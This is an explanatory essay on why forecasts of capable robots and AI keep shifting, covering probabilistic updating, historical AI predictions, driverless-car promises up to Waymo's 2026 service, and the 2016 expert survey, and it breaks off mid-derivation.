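# Why forecasts of when capable robots will arrive keep changing, and what expert surveys show

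## What a robot forecast says, and what counts as a revision

Robot forecasts are estimates of when machines will be able to do physical work that people now do, such as folding laundry, driving a taxi or wiring a house. Scientists and company founders have announced such dates since the 1960s. Since 2016, researchers have also surveyed large groups of AI specialists, who answer with probabilities.

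Forecasts of when robots will arrive change often. A forecaster may say a household robot is ten years away, then five, then twelve, all within a couple of years. Sometimes the forecaster has learned something. Other times a year has simply passed, an interviewer has asked a slightly different question, or an impressive video has made people excited. To tell these causes apart, we need to know exactly what the forecaster predicted, and "when will AI robotics arrive?" is too vague a question to have one answer.

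### One robot, several dates

A robot forecast can give a date for any of several milestones, meaning defined achievements. One is a robot folding a shirt on a laboratory table. Another, which might come years later, is a robot folding whatever it finds, without help, in homes it has never entered. A third is a company selling such a robot, and a fourth is the robot reaching millions of homes, which takes factories, repair shops and price cuts.

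On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the cleaning-robot company iRobot, published a table of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. He gave separate dates for three stages of a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter. He predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. A reporter could fairly quote any of the three as Brooks's date for home robots, although each is a lower limit rather than his best guess.

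Even whether such a robot has been demonstrated depends on who is judging. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that nobody had yet done it. Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner navigate a house well but cannot handle a step. He does not count small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children. A judge who did count them might reach a different verdict. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still saw no laboratory demonstration and thought his two product dates might prove too early.

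In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blames many bad predictions on people confusing one time scale with another. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then takes twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after about fifty years of use at scale. Hype moves much faster than any of these. Brooks generalised the figures from cases he picked himself, and when a reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, he dismissed the idea without offering data. But the distinction between the stages doesn't depend on the figures, because deployment still takes time after a laboratory success.

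Survey researchers usually distinguish feasibility from adoption. Feasibility means that a machine could be built to do the task, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption means that machines do the task at scale in homes, on roads or in workplaces. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and told them to treat a task as feasible if a lab with top-level resources could get it working in under a year if it tried. By that definition, a laundry robot can be feasible for decades without anyone building one. This makes the forecast hard to score, because there may never be a visible event that marks the milestone. In questions about human work as a whole, Grace and colleagues added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but they concede that some respondents may have answered about adoption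 anyway.

### From a curve to a median date

A careful forecaster estimates the probability that one fixed milestone will have been reached by each of several years, rather than naming a single year. The probabilities might be 10% by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2060, and they can only rise for later years. The median date is the year when the probability reaches 50%, here 2036. The forecaster thinks the robot is as likely to arrive after that year as before it.

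Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent for each task. They fitted a smooth rising curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each set of three points, then averaged all respondents' curves for the task. The averaged curve for installing the electrical wiring in a new home reached 50% after 17 years. Some respondents gave probabilities for set years and others gave years for set probabilities, and this difference alone shifts the answers.

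Two people can share a median of 2036 but differ widely in how certain they are. One may put the middle 80% of the probability between 2032 and 2042, while the other spreads it from 2028 to 2090. The same piece of news can reasonably move the second person's median much further.

The most likely single year also differs from the median, and usually comes earlier when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as most technology forecasts do. Newspapers confused the two when covering the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches top human experts across intellectual work) rather than robots. In April 2025 it published a scenario, *AI 2027*, built around a year its authors considered the most likely. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back the end of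 the world. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, the reporters had compared the old most likely year with a new median. They had also taken the default setting on the group's website, which reflected Eli Lifland's assumptions, for the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. These errors accounted for part of the reported change, but Kokotajlo's own median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

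### Why a date changes

A revision is a change in the forecast for the same milestone. It can be measured in calendar dates or in years left to wait, and a forecast can change by one measure but not the other. Someone who predicts 2040 in 2026 and 2041 in 2027 has moved the date a year later, but the wait is 14 years in both forecasts.

New evidence is the legitimate reason to revise a forecast. Lifland's forecasts, which the AI Futures Project has set out with his reasons, include a clear example. In July 2022 he moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050 because AI systems had done much better than he expected on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. For robots, similar evidence would be a machine that tidies one unfamiliar kitchen after another with nobody steering it, though how far any single demonstration should move a forecast depends on how surprising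 it was.

Changing the question can look the same as revising the forecast. Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxi services would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he meant cars with no human help. In 2026 he relaxed the definition to include services in which a remote worker can intervene, "since the world has changed out from under me", and judged that his prediction would still hold. Brooks disclosed the change, but a forecaster who made the same change without saying so could move a predicted date years earlier and appear to be responding to new evidence.

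A survey's median forecast can change when different people answer, even if nobody has revised a forecast. Suppose that six of ten researchers surveyed say 2050 and four say 2032, so the median is 2050. If next year's survey reaches ten other researchers, of whom four say 2050 and six say 2032, the median will be 2032, eighteen years earlier.

The remaining cause of revisions is mood. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he half remembers the cause as "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". This explanation is unusually honest, but it doesn't show whether he was responding to evidence. He may have heard good arguments from these people, or he may have drifted toward their mood.

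Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives a purer example from his own experience. He had long expected that researchers would put lifelike artificial characters into a simulated town. When a paper appeared with a picture of 25 of them in one, he felt his beliefs shift abruptly, although he had learned almost nothing and the idea had only become more vivid.

### How a date slips when nobody has erred

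The passing of time deserves separate treatment, because it produces revisions that look like embarrassments and may be nothing of the kind.

Suppose a milestone has a constant 7% chance of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived before. The chance that it still has not arrived after *n* years is 0.93ⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* is ln 0.5 / ln 0.93, or about 9.6. A forecaster who starts at the beginning of 2026 therefore gives a median date in mid-2035. If the milestone has not arrived a year later, the chance for each coming year is still 7% and the median wait is still 9.6 years, so the median date moves to mid-2036. After five years without it, the date is mid-2040, although the forecaster has made no mistake and has put the milestone about ten years away throughout.

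A flat annual chance suits a milestone that depends on a lucky break. Most people who forecast robots believe instead that progress accumulates, so the chance should rise from year to year. If it is 2% in the first year, 4% in the second, 6% in the third and so on, the median wait starts at about 7.6 years, and five years without the robot push the median date back by only about 1.6 years in total. The date still moves because each year without the robot rules out the earliest remaining arrival dates, which makes the median of the rest later.

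Doubt about the whole approach has the opposite effect and can push the forecast date back by more than a year for each year that passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that current methods are nearly sufficient, with a 20% chance of success each year, or that they are missing something basic, with a 2% chance. The median wait starts at a little over eight years. After five years without a robot, the second possibility is much more likely and the median remaining wait is about 19 years, so the date has slipped by sixteen years in five. The amount of slippage is therefore some evidence of what a forecaster believed. A date that recedes one year per year fits a belief that success depends on lucky breaks. It fits badly with a claim of steady, visible progress, and a forecaster who makes that claim should explain why the date moved.

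A basic rule of probability is that a coherent forecaster cannot expect to revise in a known direction. If you expect to be more confident next year, on average over everything you might see, you already have reason to be more confident today. The forecaster with the 7% chance may seem to break this rule, because they can predict with 93% confidence that next year's date will be later.

The words "on average" resolve the clash. At the start of 2026 that forecaster gives the milestone a 51.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. A year on, there is a 93% chance that this figure will have dropped to 48.0% and a 7% chance that the robot will have arrived and the figure will be 100%. Weight the two outcomes and the result is 51.6% again. Carlsmith makes the point with a newspaper: someone 99% sure of an election result is 99% sure that tomorrow's paper will raise that confidence a little, and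 the remaining 1% covers a collapse to zero. The likely direction can be known in advance. The average change must be nil. (This holds for probabilities and for the average date, but not exactly for the median date, which is one reason to prefer probabilities when checking a forecaster.)

Forecasters can use the rule to detect when mood is affecting their estimates. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that some lab will show a robot folding laundry in strangers' homes next year, and knows that after such a video he would give 50% to a product being on sale by 2032. His estimate today must then be at least 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, even if a year without the video would reduce it to zero. If he says 25% now and jumps to 50% when the video appears, he has reacted to something he expected as if it were a surprise. Carlsmith, who applies this reasoning to fears about AI, still sees value in gut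 reactions. He tends to trust the reaction he would have after seeing the thing up close, and wants to account for it beforehand. He also derives from this reasoning that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double.

### A test for too much movement

Outsiders seldom know what a forecaster expected to see. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), presents a check that needs only the sequence of stated probabilities. If *p* is the probability of a yes-or-no event, uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and is zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a coherent forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, so someone who makes large revisions should, as a rule, end up closer to certainty.

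The chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

The proof is one line of algebra. If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). This product averages zero for a coherent forecaster, because *p* is already known when the news arrives and the average of the possible values of *q* is *p*. The formula also shows that the test detects a habit of drifting back toward 50%.

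Suppose a forecaster answers the same question five times: will a robot that does household laundry be on sale by the end of 2035?

| Stated probability | Squared change | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | 0.2100 |
| 55% | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |
| 35% | 0.0400 | 0.2275 |
| 60% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| 30% | 0.0900 | 0.2100 |

A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% should make squared changes totaling 0.21, on average, by the time the outcome is known. This forecaster's squared changes already total 0.255, and the forecast is back at 30%, as uncertain as it was at the start.

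These swings could be bad luck rather than overreaction, because the rule concerns averages, not single paths. Perhaps a lab reported success in fifty homes, a journalist found that people had been steering the robots from another room, a rival repeated the feat without remote control, and then a safety recall stopped everything. A reader's comment under Carlsmith's essay suggests a way to calculate how likely such a path is. A coherent forecaster at 30% has at most a 30/55 chance of rising to 55%, since a higher chance would pull the average above 30%. The same reasoning caps the chance of each later swing, and multiplying the caps gives about one in eight, so up to five of forty coherent forecasters could be expected to follow this path.

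The formal thresholds allow even more movement. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in a draft of their paper, derive a bound under which someone who starts at 30% would need a total movement of about 2.5 before that path alone justified rejecting coherence at the usual 5% level. Our forecaster would have to go round the loop ten times to reach it. They think the true thresholds are lower, perhaps half as high, but reaching those would still take several loops. Excess movement also has more than one cause, since people may overrate new signals, forget old ones or answer carelessly.

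The test is much stronger when applied to many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. Only implausibly sloppy reporting could explain the excess. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by close to the warranted amount. Robot experts are a different group forecasting a different subject, but it is sensible to expect a modest amount of overreaction from them too.

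Whether people revise a forecast too much or too little probably depends on the kind of news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people revise their beliefs too much after weak signals and too little after strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The short robot videos that come out every week are mostly weak signals.

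The test requires probabilities for a fixed deadline, but most public robot forecasts give only a date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values, however erratic, can show that a forecaster revised irrationally unless the spread is also known. If an average date moves five years later and then five years earlier, the total movement is 50 squared years (5² + 5²). For a forecaster whose dates had a standard deviation of 15 years (a variance of 225), that is consistent with rational updating if the standard deviation narrows to about 13. For one who claimed a standard deviation of four years, it is more than three times the initial variance of 16.

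Kokotajlo's dates raise this difficulty. They moved later through 2025. Then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, within three months. These shifts may reflect real news or needless revision, and the medians alone are not enough to tell which. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported slightly earlier dates and "somewhat more" confidence. It is useful to report the change in confidence, even without giving a variance, but a variance would be more precise.

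## Early predictions and driverless cars: dates that slipped, 1965 to 2026

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote the line from Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which would put the deadline in 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. He also read the sentences that follow, in which Simon distinguished what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. He was wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but much more accurate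 about which jobs would be automated last.

By 1972 many researchers were cautious. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on when a computer would show adult human intelligence. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Michie explained little about the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong 43 years later.

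AI's reputation for wild optimism comes largely from a few people who volunteered dates, though one famous prediction is disputed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence, able to grease a car and tell a joke, in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

Other forecasters revised their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, but by 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994. His date had moved back two years for every year that passed, as we would expect from someone losing faith in the methods. A 1978 article reported that John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, thought domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

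Michie explained why robots in particular would be hard to build. A chess amateur can see that a grandmaster's game is deep, but walking around and handling objects look easy because everyone has mastered them through a lifetime of unnoticed practice. He compared the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon with a machine sent to the tobacconist's and back. Simple equations describe the Moon trip, but the machine going to the shop may find the stairs blocked and the front door locked.

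In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that when researchers connected cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, their reasoning programs performed like college freshmen, while their robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed the difference to evolution, since seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over perhaps a hundred thousand. He estimated that ordinary computers matched people in narrow kinds of reasoning but were a million times less capable in perception and movement.

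Moravec then published dates that were far too early anyway. He predicted that general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010, learn from their mistakes from 2010, and reason in the 2030s. He thought the first of these robots needed a computer that could do a billion operations per second, about a thousand times the speed of a 1991 desktop. Home computers reached roughly that speed around 2000, but the robots did not arrive. He had based his date on computer speed, which was easy to extrapolate, but speed was not the main difficulty.

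### Always twenty years away

People have joked for decades that AI is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested whether past predictions fit that pattern. The paper covers human-level AI in general rather than robots, but it shows how collecting old predictions and looking for a pattern can go wrong.

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the year to which a forecaster gave 50% probability, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He had to decide case by case whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. Read as a range, "within about 100 years" gives a date fifty years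 earlier than "in about 100 years" does.

Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 other predictions (39%). The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Fifteen predictions whose deadlines had already passed had much the same spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They had reason to expect this, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever found out. They also tested another joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save themselves from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

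The comparison of experts with others rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, in which "expert authority" meant roughly an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman's reliance on an expert. Moravec and Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again using the forecasters' actual fields.

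| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, though some contain only a few people. AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose that work. Predictions still favour one range, but less strongly, and that range is now sixteen years wide instead of ten.

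The research group AI Impacts later cleaned up the MIRI dataset of AI predictions. It removed duplicates, survey averages and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added missing ones. The cleaned version, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's coded dates was still 2030.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2005, two ten-year predictions and one twenty-year prediction have failed, but no thirty-year prediction has come due. The failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits never changed. If the failures instead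 resemble the full set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then habits probably changed, and we cannot assume that recent forecasters are repeating the old mistake.

A forecaster who sees the same chance of success every year will always have the same median wait, so repeatedly answering "twenty years" does not prove that the forecaster is irrational.

The best-supported finding is that people who announce dates predict earlier ones than people who answer surveys. When AI Impacts compared similar groups, the gap was roughly a decade. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, also from AI Impacts, puts the error in median estimates at less than a decade. People have more reason to publish a date if it is exciting, and companies with a product to sell have even more reason, so we should expect carmakers' announced dates to be early even before checking how they turned out.

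### Three races

Driverless cars are the fullest test of a robot forecast because the public has watched them go from a failed demonstration to a paid service. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted self-driving vehicles and offered $1 million for the fastest one over about 150 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen finalists set out on March 13, 2004. The best of them got about seven miles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). DARPA (2004) nevertheless told Congress that the event had been a success.

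DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) quotes a commentator who recalled that the agency had expected perhaps half a dozen teams for its first driverless-car race, in 2004, and got more than 100, at a time when most robots could barely cross a laboratory floor. DARPA (2014) counts 195 entrants for the second race, on October 8, 2005. Five of the 23 finalists completed the 132-mile course, and all but one beat the best distance of the year before. *Computerized Car Is Champ* (Orenstein, 2005) reports that Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. "The impossible has been achieved," said Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team.

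Anyone who predicted after the first race that cars were ten years from driving themselves across a desert had good reason to revise that forecast after the second. But the teams had received the route as a list of coordinates two hours before the start, and the cars met no traffic.

So DARPA added traffic to its next race. On November 3, 2007, eleven driverless cars entered a mock city on a disused air base in Victorville, California. They had to drive about 60 miles and obey traffic law while sharing the roads with one another and with cars driven by professional stunt drivers. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won with an average speed of 14 miles per hour. The mock city had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

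DARPA presents the race as proof to the world about autonomous urban driving. The race was good evidence that a car could merge, park and negotiate an intersection, but it provided almost no evidence about safety. If a car goes *n* miles without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per mile (at that rate, a clean run would happen about 5% of the time). Six perfect runs would have totaled about 360 miles, which is compatible with a serious failure every 120 miles. The runs weren't perfect, either. Five of the eleven cars did not finish, and two that did, from MIT and Cornell, bumped into each other. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show by this method that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

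William Whittaker, who led the winning team, said in Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge* that "once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back". Eleven years later, however, many people in the industry became less optimistic about what was possible.

### The promises

Google began its driverless-car project in 2009 and recruited from the racing teams, including Thrun. By August 2012 its cars had driven 300,000 miles on public roads with an employee ready to take the wheel. This was an advance on Victorville because the cars were now among ordinary drivers and pedestrians. A month later Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have the technology within five years. Carmakers then announced their own dates.

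| Who, and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, tested cars with nobody in the driver's seat from late 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | In 2020 Nissan was selling driver assistance |
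| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service in 2021 | Ford never launched it |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
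| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 robotaxis of one model in its first two years of production | Waymo's whole fleet was still far smaller in late 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first public rides began in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the car |

These promises are not a random sample, because people remember the misses. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is even more selective. It lists 44 failed AI predictions by 30 people, including 21 predictions from 2016 or later, and deliberately leaves out successes. Lists like these can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail. But the promises in the table came from some of the best-funded companies in the field, and the promised dates were all too early.

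One cause was probably that people judged the cars from short rides. If a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles, a journalist who takes it on a ten-mile trip has a 99% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. A taxi service whose cars together drive half a million miles a day would face 500 rescues a day, some of them on fast roads. A test ride shows that the car can handle ordinary driving, but the business also depends on how it handles a mattress in the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and thousands of other situations that are each unlikely to come up on any one trip. Engineers at these companies certainly knew this, but they did not know how many such situations there were or how long each would take to fix, and their employers announced dates as though they did.

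Both promises also required more than good software. Ford needed a factory line for a car without pedals and federal permission to sell it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, acknowledged in 2019 that the company's robotaxis would need regulators' approval.

### The retreat

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking away. Pedestrians in the road are not very rare, so the crash was evidence that at least one leading developer was further from a finished product than its public plans implied.

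The companies began to change their dates. When Waymo opened a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018, its cars still carried safety drivers. In April 2019, Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted the company had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, and said their first uses would be narrow and confined to mapped areas. In July, Cruise gave up its plan to launch in 2019. Uber handed its driverless unit to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own unit to Toyota a few months later.

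In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, the company they had jointly funded to build their driverless system. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. By then Waymo had been giving the public rides with nobody at the wheel for two years, but Farley's claim was still defensible because it was limited to profitable vehicles at scale. Argo's closure chiefly showed how much more money the work needed and how long Ford was willing to wait, not that driverless cars did not work.

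Cruise's end shows that a robotaxi service depends on regulators' permission as well as driving skill. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The human driver caused the initial collision, but the robotaxi failed to understand the unusual situation and dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

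### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo continued and is now by far the largest US operator. The most reliable figures come from California, where companies must report their trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to commission data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. It was the company's busiest month in the state.

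Outside California the service has spread quickly, although the numbers come mostly from the company and the press. When it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) put the total at 14 cities. Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counted 13 metropolitan areas on almost the same day. In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in one week, according to Lambert (2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

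Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, they would cover the 240 million miles calculated earlier in about fourteen months. A company with twenty test cars could never have driven that far, so it could not have fully proved its cars were safe before deploying them. Regulators had to let the service grow based on data about less serious crashes, which happen often enough to count much sooner.

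Tesla has far fewer robotaxis than Musk forecast. In *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo*, Hale (2026) estimates Tesla's fleet at about 34 cars, against roughly 3,000 for Waymo. This is a blogger's estimate rather than an operator's or regulator's figure, but even if it were ten times too low, Tesla would have a few hundred robotaxis more than six years after it was supposed to have a million.

Cost remains a problem. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Human taxi drivers also spend time between fares, but a driverless car has expensive sensors and still needs people to clean it, charge it and help it remotely when it gets stuck. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October, or about one in 70,000 of the roughly 290 million vehicles registered in the United States.

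### How wrong the forecasts were

It would be easy to conclude that everyone who forecast driverless cars was simply wrong. The answer depends on which milestone we score.

Brin's five-year forecast ran out in September 2017. Within about two months, Waymo announced that it was running cars on public roads in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat. His date was very close to when the technology could be built, but he had predicted that ordinary people would be able to use it, and that was three years early for one group of suburbs and longer for most cities. Ford promised a ride service for 2021, and by then a rival was running one, though not in high volume and with cars that still had pedals. Ford's engineers may have judged the state of the technology fairly well while the company badly misjudged its own ability to build a business from it.

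The defence can go too far, because nearly any failed forecast looks better if we narrow the milestone afterwards, for example from driverless cars in general to driverless cars in a sunny suburb with wide roads that the company has mapped. The survey definition of feasibility is a fairer test. It counts a task as feasible if a well-funded lab could get it working within a year. By about 2017, carrying passengers around a mapped suburb met that definition, but driving anywhere a competent person can drive, which is what Tesla promised, did not. Tesla's cross-country trip failed as a demonstration, so slow adoption cannot explain that failure, and permit delays cannot plausibly explain how far the company fell short of a million robotaxis.

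An eventual success also doesn't make an earlier missed date correct. DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, looking back on the races, says they made fleets of autonomous cars "a near certainty for the first quarter of the 21st century". That forecast came true, with Waymo carrying paying passengers in several cities before the end of 2025. But it allowed about twenty years from the first race to a working fleet, while carmakers at the time allowed three to seven years from announcement to product. It was also much less demanding than the carmakers' forecasts, since a fleet of almost any size would have satisfied it.

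Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf, who cites a *Semafor* report based on people familiar with the company's plans. Waymo and Jaguar also announced a figure of 20,000 in 2018, when Waymo had not yet opened a public driverless service and the forecast depended on unfinished software. Now the cars carry passengers every day, and the date depends mainly on how fast Waymo can build, staff and pay for a fleet five times as large as today's, and on whether more cities and states allow it to operate.

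## 2016 to 2022: the first repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are a useful check on announced dates like the carmakers', because the surveyor chooses whom to ask and reaches many researchers who would never have published a date. Repeating the same questions some years later can show whether opinion has moved. The repeat survey usually asks new people, which statisticians call a repeated cross-section. A matched panel, which asks the same people again, is rarer and harder because most of them don't reply the second time.

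### What researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) answered. The email did not mention the subject, to avoid drawing replies mainly from people with strong opinions about the future of AI.

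Respondents forecast when 32 milestones would become feasible. Each person received a random selection of questions, so only 24 to 52 people considered any one milestone. Three of the milestones required a robot body. Some respondents also forecast when machines could take over particular occupations, including two that involve a lot of physical work.

| Milestone, as put in 2016 | Answers | Years to a 50% chance | Median date |
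|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 30 | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | 35 | 8.4 | 2024 |
| Do a truck driver's job | – | about 11 | 2027 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 28 | 11.8 | 2028 |
| Do a surgeon's job | – | about 37 | 2053 |

As a group, these researchers expected a robot to fold laundry in 5.6 years, software to translate as well as a fluent amateur in 8 years, and a program to write a good high-school history essay in 9.6 years. This order is odd, because Michie and Moravec had warned decades earlier that handling objects only looks easier than intellectual work.

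The respondents' background may explain this. They were machine-learning researchers, 82% of them in universities, and the selection didn't require experience with robots. Grace and colleagues compared their general results with those of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who surveyed roboticists in 2017. The roboticists' median date for machines that outdo people at everything was 2065, close to the machine-learning researchers' date. The similar dates offer some reassurance about the general question, but they don't show whether roboticists would have agreed about laundry.

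That general question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, which puts the median date at 2061.

### From three answers to one date

No respondent was shown a curve or asked to draw one. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years after which each would apply. The other half received three waiting times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. The cumulative gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three points has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ* measured in years, and the probability that the milestone has arrived after *t* years is

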